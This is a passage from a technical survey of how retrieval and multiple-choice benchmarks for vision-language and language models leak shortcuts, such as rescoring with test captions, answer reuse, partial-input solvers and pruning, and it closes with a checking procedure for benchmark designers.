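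The gains from training banks vary widely. In Wang, Jian and Xue's tests, inverted softmax raised CLIP4Clip's score from 41.85% to 45.93% on ActivityNet, but only from 44.10% to 44.20% on MSR-VTT. It reduced the hubs on MSR-VTT, where a measure of how unevenly retrievals were spread over the videos fell from 1.13 to 0.18. Spreading retrievals more evenly evidently doesn't ensure that captions are matched to the right videos. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, CLIP's score for finding photographs fell from 58.98% to 57.78%.

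An unsuitable bank can also make retrieval worse. When Bogolin and colleagues used descriptions of film clips as the bank for MSR-VTT, inverted softmax lowered TT-CE+'s score from 14.9% to 11.6%. They avoided the loss by rescoring a query only if its top-ranked video had also ranked first for at least one caption in the bank.

Galanopoulos and Mezaris (2022), in *Are all combinations equal?*, tested fixed background queries on two large video collections where a query can have many correct answers. The one-to-one rule doesn't hold there, so it can't explain any benefit from the background queries. They measured average precision, which is higher when the correct videos rank nearer the top.

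| Queries used for rescoring | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.259 |
| 60 or 200 captions from the training data | 0.262 |
| Queries for the same collection from other years | 0.268 |
| The other test queries | 0.269 |

Queries of the same kind worked almost as well as the test queries, and both gave only a small improvement. This supports Yakovlev and colleagues' point that the captions used for rescoring should resemble the test captions. It also suggests that the test captions themselves add little when several videos can be correct.

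### Recent practice

*Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) compares the two sources of captions on 2,500 COCO photographs, each with one test caption at a time. A separate query bank raised recall by 1.7 to 2.1 points, while inverted and dual softmax with all the test captions raised it by 7.4 to 10.0 points. Vo and colleagues say the larger gains come from exploiting the fact that each image has one query. The methods also use different formulas, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the one-to-one rule's contribution, but it agrees with most of Yakovlev and colleagues' results.

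Vo and colleagues also found a related leak in their own method, which helps a model by comparing each test caption with the other captions of a photograph. Researchers have to leave the test caption out of the correct photograph's set because it is one of that photograph's five captions. If they make no change to the other sets, the correct photograph has four captions and every other photograph has five, and this difference leaks information about the answer into the scoring.

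With this setup, one of their scoring formulas seemed to improve caption retrieval on COCO by 5.3 to 8.1 points. When they held out one caption from every photograph, the improvement was at most 0.7 points. Removing a random caption from each of the wrong photographs eliminated only about half of the difference. The rest came from using the query to choose which caption to remove from the correct photograph.

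Other recent work tries to correct hubs without processing the test captions jointly. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) applies Sinkhorn rescoring to a bank of queries and a bank of candidates to estimate each test candidate's popularity, then subtracts that estimate from the candidate's similarity to a new query. *NeighborRetr* (2025) deals with hubs during training and distinguishes good hubs from bad ones, since some items really are relevant to many queries.

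### When another item's answer is also correct

Some answers that a retrieval set treats as wrong may also be correct. Ordinary retrieval sets have no filter like VCR's similarity penalty, because every item automatically becomes a distractor for all the others.

Chun and colleagues (2022) measured the problem in *ECCV Caption*, a re-annotation of part of COCO. They used five models to find likely matches missing from the original labels, and people then checked these matches. The new labels contain 8.5 times as many correct photographs per caption as the originals, and 3.6 times as many correct captions per photograph. A model can therefore lose credit on the original test for choosing a photograph that fits the caption.

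Rescoring with all the test captions can hide this fault. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the caption "A woman is decorating her finger nail" fits several videos of people painting nails. Before rescoring, it ranks first for all of them, and the test counts most of these matches as wrong. Rescoring with dual softmax lowers the caption's score with the other videos, so each is matched to its own, more specific caption. Recall rises even though the original matches were true descriptions.

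Cheng and colleagues suggest that vague captions explain why dual softmax helped more with finding captions than with finding videos. If so, part of the gain comes from guessing which of several true captions the test counts as correct. Someone searching for any video of nail painting wouldn't benefit from that part of the gain.

Correcting the labels would show how much of the gain depends on missing matches. Vo and colleagues did this for their method of comparing captions with captions. The method improved photograph retrieval by 4.9 to 12.0 points with the original COCO labels and by 3.1 to 11.5 points with the *ECCV Caption* labels. They don't report the same check for inverted or dual softmax.

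### When the distractors are about something else

Many distractors have the opposite fault of being too easy to reject. Shirakawa and colleagues (2024) examined an extreme case in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, a study of programs that use brain scans to reconstruct pictures people have seen. They found that the pictures in a popular dataset fell into a limited number of clusters, and that the training and test pictures overlapped in the kinds of things they showed. Methods that seemed to work well on this dataset did poorly on another. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that the programs may mostly recognise a familiar category and then generate a convincing picture of it.

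As calculated earlier, a program that can only tell ten categories apart would average 95% when each picture has a single random distractor. Its recall at rank 1 would be only 1% on a set of 1,000 pictures split equally among the categories, because it would have to guess among the 100 pictures in the right category. A large retrieval set gives some protection because it contains many similar candidates. But a model can still succeed without using finer details if each candidate has its own combination of objects.

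Liu, Xiong and colleagues found only 103 captions in the 1,000-caption MSR-VTT test that depended on small objects or slight movements, such as a cat being washed with a little brush. On these, TS2-Net scored 79.6% and CLIP4Clip 39.8%, which looks like a large advantage for TS2-Net in recognising detail.

The full results suggest that the selection favoured TS2-Net. On all 1,000 captions, TS2-Net scored 47.0%, compared with a published score of 44.5% for CLIP4Clip. If both CLIP4Clip figures come from the same version of the model, CLIP4Clip did slightly better on the other 897 captions, with about 45% against 43%. The count of 103 is therefore more informative than the gap in scores. It shows that the researchers judged about nine tenths of the test not to depend on such details.

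### Pairs that differ by a negation

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) avoided easy distractors in *NevIR*, a test of text retrieval. Each item has two documents that differ only by a negation, and two queries that each match a different document. For example, one document might state that a medicine is safe during pregnancy and the other that it isn't. A model has to rank the right document first for both queries. Recognising the topic doesn't help, because both documents have the same one.

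This small retrieval set is a mirrored pair, so a model that ignores the negation gets no credit and random ranking succeeds 25% of the time. Most of the models Weller and colleagues tested did no better than random ranking. The best were cross-encoders, which process the query and document together. Models that turn each text into a separate vector did much worse, but they are common in large search systems because they can process the documents in advance.

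*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen et al., 2025) repeated and extended the tests. Large language models that ranked both documents together for each query did best, but still worse than people. Seeing both documents makes the negation easier to notice, but it doesn't allow elimination across items, because the model never sees the other query. Rescoring with both queries would allow elimination and raise the chance level from 25% to 50%.

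Van den Elsen and colleagues also trained models on *NevIR* and on *ExcluIR*, a test with queries that specify what to exclude. Training on one didn't reliably improve results on the other. A higher *NevIR* score after training on *NevIR* may therefore reflect familiarity with that test's kind of negation more than a general ability to understand negation.

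## Before-and-after studies of rebuilt benchmarks

Designers who find a shortcut can replace the distractors, remove the affected items or stop offering options. Faulty items also lower scores, so a lower score afterwards doesn't prove that the repair worked. The most informative studies measure partial-input and full-input accuracy before and after the change.

### Borrowing distractors from other items

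In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested reused correct answers as a replacement for machine-written distractors. They used ten-second clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one road user does, such as turning, reversing or changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a full-sentence answer, and in the first version of the test it also wrote the three distractors.

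The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on items that had these distractors and included the video, then tested it with the video blanked out. It scored 91.9% on most kinds of item, which is 66.9 points above chance. The researchers had found no obvious giveaways when they read a sample of the distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only 38.1% without the video, 13 points above chance.

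For the second version, they kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. For each item, they picked three other manoeuvres, took a correct answer describing each one from another clip, and changed the identifier so that every option referred to the same road user. In some items, the correct answer is that the road user isn't visible, so the table separates items by whether they offer that option.

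| Test condition after training | Machine-written distractors | Reused answers |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 93.8% | 75.7% |
| Blank video, "not visible" isn't an option | 91.9% | 27.9% |
| Blank video, "not visible" is a wrong option | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| Blank video, "not visible" is correct | 99.7% | 100% |

With reused answers as the wrong options, the model chose "not visible" almost every time it was available, which is a sensible response to a blank video. Without that option, it scored 2.9 points above chance. With machine-written distractors, it often chose the correct answer even when "not visible" was available.

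The 27.9% probably underestimates how much the text alone helps in finding the correct answer. The model was trained with the video, so its training put little pressure on it to learn weak clues in the wording. Training another copy without the video would be a stricter test.

The figure also leaves out the items where reuse is least even. "Not visible" is correct in 18.8% of items, while each of the other 12 labels is correct in 6% to 8%. If the researchers drew the three wrong labels with equal probability, "not visible" would be a wrong option in about 20% of items, so it would be correct nearly half the times it appeared. A solver that chose "not visible" whenever it appeared, and guessed otherwise, would score about 34% without using the video or any clue in the wording.

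Kulgod and colleagues didn't test for mismatch between video and options. Such a test would have to remove both the question and the identifiers in the options, because both identify the road user. If a clip shows one vehicle making a U-turn and nothing that fits the other three options, a model could then answer correctly without knowing which vehicle the question is about.

The fall in accuracy with the video, from 93.8% to 75.7%, could be due to the loss of the shortcut or to borrowed answers that are also true. Expert labellers answered 88.7% of a sample of the original items correctly, but they didn't check the new ones. Further training suggests that most of the new items are sound. The first model was trained with its visual components fixed. When the researchers trained those too, accuracy with the video rose to 88.1%, and it reached 92.1% when they also left the options out of many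 early training items. Accuracy with a blank video stayed just below 30%.

### Training on the test set

Designers can remove exploitable items instead of replacing their distractors, but they first have to identify those items. Brown and colleagues do this by training a solver on the test set itself. They leave out the images and divide the items into five equal groups, called folds. They then train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four folds and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each fold held out once, so every item gets a score from a model that never trained on it.

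The same model's score before training shows how much it could already answer from general knowledge or existing habits. The difference between its scores before and after training measures what it learned from patterns in the test. The score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option on multiple-choice items, and it reflects how close the model came on questions with a numerical answer.

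| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The gains are largest on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, two tests of visual and spatial ability whose designers generated questions from templates. In CV-Bench, for example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. An untrained model can miss such patterns. The untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

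A small gain doesn't mean that a benchmark requires the image. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without it, probably from knowledge of the academic subjects that MMMU covers. The method takes fairly little computation, about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

### Removing the exploitable items

Brown and colleagues also developed an automatic pruning method that repeatedly removes the items the solver answers best and retrains the solver on the rest. But they made their released benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using filters they wrote by hand for each question type. These filters remove questions with predictable answers, such as the size of a dishwasher, since nearly all dishwashers measure about 90 centimetres in their longest dimension. The filters removed 54% of VSI-Bench.

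The researchers measured the effect with a video model trained on 10,000 questions made from the same templates. They also removed items at random as a control.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Without video | With video | Gain from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters, 54% removed | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Automatic pruning within question types, 54% removed | | | 14.1 to 14.7 |
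| Random removal, 54% removed | | | 12.4 |

The filters target predictable answers, so the lower score without video is partly guaranteed. The larger gain from video is better evidence that the remaining items depend more on the video, because removing items at random left the gain unchanged. But the gain rose substantially for only two of the seven models, those that had scored highest without video. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it fell from 9.0 to 8.5 points.

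Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. An item that survives one solver may also be easy for another. A second solver, which used hand-designed features such as the average size of each type of object, selected 1,000 items for removal, and the language model selected 200. The two sets shared 68 items, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

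*SUREON* combined pruning with new distractors for its questions about surgical videos. It discarded questions that a group of models, some of them trained on the dataset's own text, could consistently answer without the video. The two changes cut the training set from 176,600 questions to 76,000. A model trained on the smaller set gained 29.1 points from seeing the video, compared with 8.7 for a model trained on the original set. Expert surgeons scored only 64.9% on the final benchmark, so some of its difficulty may come from unclear questions.

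### Why linked items belong in the same fold

If questions about the same scene end up in different folds, a solver can learn facts about the scene from one question and use them in another. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in the same fold, their feature-based solver's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain from training fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

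They don't discuss items that share answers, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to those items. If a designer randomly divides a benchmark of four-option items with equal reuse into five folds, each round trains on 80% of the items. A solver that rejects the answers it remembers would then score about 74% from the options alone, as with the random 80% training split earlier.

With mirrored pairs, the solver would score about 90%. Four times out of five, the other half of the pair is in the training folds and reveals the answer, and the rest of the time the solver guesses. A model that hasn't seen the other items' answers couldn't use this method, so a designer who attributed the high score to shortcuts in the wording might remove sound items.

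Items that share an answer should therefore stay in the same fold. This is easy with mirrored pairs, but in a large pool, chains of shared answers may connect almost every item to every other. The designer then has to form the folds before assigning distractors, as VCR's designers did when they divided their dataset by film.

Pruning can also undo the protection that answer reuse provides. When a designer removes an item, its correct answer may remain as a distractor elsewhere, although it is no longer correct anywhere. Removing one half of a mirrored pair leaves an ordinary two-option item that a solver may be able to answer from the options alone. To keep the balance, the designer must remove linked items together or reassign the distractors.

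### Selecting items that models get wrong

The most extreme partial-input scores in these studies come from a medical benchmark. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 7,706 questions with medical images from six datasets. They then built a 1,000-item subset from three of the datasets. They chose items partly for difficulty and how much they seemed to depend on the image, and filtered or repaired items with known shortcuts.

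| Available information | Six original datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 29.7% | 12.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |

The two columns cover different mixes of datasets, so the differences between them don't exactly measure the effect of the repair. But the low scores are striking. Removing every clue from the text would only lower a solver's score to chance, which is about 20% or more, so it wouldn't explain a score of 5.2%.

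Selecting items that models get wrong can produce scores like these. Suppose a solver guesses on 1,000 five-option items and gets 200 right. If the designer removes those 200, the solver's answers to the remaining 800 are all wrong, so its score falls from 20% to zero. The remaining items haven't changed, and another solver that guesses would still score about 20% on them.

Real models don't guess independently, so an item that misleads one may mislead similar models too. The 5.2% therefore reflects the kinds of model that shaped the selection more than the text itself. To measure how much information the text still contains, researchers would need to test models that played no part in the selection. They should also train a solver on the options. On MedThinkVQA, one of the three source datasets, such a solver scored 57.8%, compared with 20% by chance.

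Selection could also explain why adding the question lowered accuracy from 28.5% to 26.6%. If the designers favoured items that models got wrong from the text, the question would tend to mislead similar models again. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 300 errors for this effect, and it judged that the question had contributed to 32. Medical experts reviewed 100 of the cases and agreed with 92% of its judgments.

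Another risk is that items with a wrong answer key appear difficult for every model. When the experts classified 70 other errors, they attributed 29, the largest group, to problems in the item or its data, 21 to failures of reasoning, and 15 to failures to understand the image. Wang and colleagues caution against applying these shares to the whole subset, but they suggest that selecting for difficulty also brought in faulty items.

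Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each item. In 306 items where the correct option stood out by its length, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two distractors without changing the question, image or correct answer. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often, so the edits didn't simply make the items harder overall.

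But the edit also reversed the length clue, because at least one distractor had to become longer than the correct answer. A tendency to pick long options, which had helped models before, now hurt them. The loss of 6.6 points may therefore be larger than what the models had gained from the original clue. The edited tags and pronouns in VCR had the same problem.

### Newly written distractors

Designers can also use a language model to write harder distractors. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, built AutoConverter, which runs GPT-4o in several roles. Some roles propose distractors based on typical errors, such as misreading the image or misunderstanding a concept, and another selects the hardest. A checker then rates from 1 to 5 how likely the item is to have only one correct answer, and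 a further role rewrites distractors in items that score below 4.

The table shows the average accuracy of four vision-language models on MMMU questions with different distractors.

| Distractors | Model accuracy | Checker's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the rewriting step | 37.8% | 4.28 |

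AutoConverter's distractors were about as difficult as those written by people. Difficulty alone is a poor goal, as the last row shows. Without the rewriting step, accuracy fell further, but the checker also flagged more items that might have a second correct answer. People who reviewed 2,400 questions accepted 95% of those the checker rated 5, 84% of those rated 4 and only 51% of those rated 1 or 2. The rating is therefore useful, but some items rated 5 are still faulty.

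All of these accuracy figures come from models given the full input, so they can't show whether the new distractors have a recognisable style. Such a style was the hidden fault in the driving study and is also a risk with GroundAttack.

Rebuilding a benchmark can make it easier to answer from the options alone, as happened with MMLU-Pro. Its designers used GPT-4-Turbo to add distractors to MMLU, raising the number of options from four to ten. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, 14 points above chance, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, 31 points above chance. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark of image questions, it scored 51% without the image or the question.

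Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker, their toolkit for detecting faults automatically, to find other problems in MMLU-Pro. It flagged implausible distractors in 17% of items, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero", and a new distractor, "does not change", means the same thing. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that fall must come from questions like this one, where a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

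### What automated checks can find

BenchMarker checks for items that appear online, shortcuts in the options, and breaches of 19 rules educators use for writing multiple-choice questions. To find shortcuts, it gives three leading models the options without the question. The models choose an option and guess what the question was. If the majority answer is correct but the guessed question differs from the real one, BenchMarker flags the item.

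On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, excluding items where the models guessed the question lowers the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. GPT-5, the best judge for this step, agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed in 64%.

The method still depends on models that haven't trained on the benchmark, so it can miss patterns that training would reveal. GoldenSwag, for example, is a cleaned version of HellaSwag, which tests whether models can choose how a short text continues. BenchMarker flagged shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 34% of GoldenSwag items. Chandak and colleagues trained a solver on the options, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, although the cleaning had lowered the scores of models that were given the options without training. BenchMarker also doesn't examine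 images, so it can't detect a mismatch between an image and an option.

Cost also limits the toolkit's use, mainly because it makes a separate model call for each of the 19 writing rules. Balepur and colleagues recommend Gemini 2.5 Flash for researchers on a small budget, since it costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and agrees with people almost as well.

Faults in benchmark items are easier to detect than to repair. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to rewrite TruthfulQA items, telling them which writing rules each item broke. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new fault. The cleaning that produced GoldenSwag also involved a trade-off, reducing the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4% while the share with grammatical mismatches between question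 and options rose from 68% to 79%.

### Answers without options

Chandak and colleagues propose giving a model only the question and having it write an answer, so that it has no options to compare or eliminate. A second language model then receives the question and a reference answer, and decides whether the written answer matches the reference.

They tested this first on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice grading reached 0.26, mostly because models chose the correct option for problems that they couldn't solve without options. The reference answer made a large difference for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, which reached 0.98 with it but only 0.72 without it.

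On two sets of academic questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent language models used as graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues found that testing models this way cost no more than a multiple-choice test and changed the ranking of several models.

Free-form answers work best for questions with few good answers, such as "What animal is running?" A question like "Why is the man running?" has many, and a single reference answer covers only one of them. Chandak and colleagues therefore filtered out questions that weren't specific enough, and suggested rewriting others or listing several reference answers. Many of VCR's questions about people's motives would probably need such changes.

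Scores can also depend on the grader. Zhang and colleagues scored the same free answers to image questions with two versions of GPT-4o, and the newer version gave consistently higher scores, by about 6%, though the ranking of models didn't change. They treat the shift in scores as a reason to prefer multiple choice, because researchers can't compare new scores with old ones after a company withdraws a grader. An open-weight grader would avoid that problem, since researchers could keep using the same version.

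A model can answer some visual questions from general knowledge even without answer options, so a benchmark with free-form answers also needs a test without the image.

### A checking procedure

The following checks cover the shortcuts to a high score that this evidence has revealed. Their order matters because uneven reuse or shared answers can distort the later results.

1. **Count how often each option is correct and how often it is wrong.** With four options per item, every answer should be a distractor three times for each time it is correct. An average of three isn't enough, because random draws would leave about 5% of answers unused as distractors, and elimination would expose them. The count should also group answers with the same meaning. In the driving study, the sentences varied but "not visible" was still correct too often.

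2. **Separate the training and test items before assigning distractors.** The designer can then check whether any distractor in the test is a correct answer in the training set. This detects the leak that lets a solver reject remembered answers. Folds for cross-validation need the same separation.

3. **Run every partial input with a trained solver.** The options alone reveal differences in style and frequency. Adding the question reveals shared words and answers of the wrong type, while adding the image instead reveals distractors that don't match the picture. Results for each type of question are more useful than one average, since opposite biases can cancel out. If the designer used some models to select items, other models should take this test.

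4. **Compare independent with joint solving.** The designer can use the same solver's scores to answer the items first separately and then by joint matching. Any improvement measures what elimination across items adds. Repeating the comparison with random scores shows how much of that is luck.

5. **Have people look for distractors that are also correct.** Reviewers should see the full item and mark every acceptable option, because asking for only the best answer can hide a second correct one. This check detects faults that lower the scores of good models, and it shows whether a drop in accuracy after a repair is legitimate.

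Designers should repeat the earlier checks whenever they replace or remove items, since deleting even one changes how often the remaining answers appear as correct and incorrect options.
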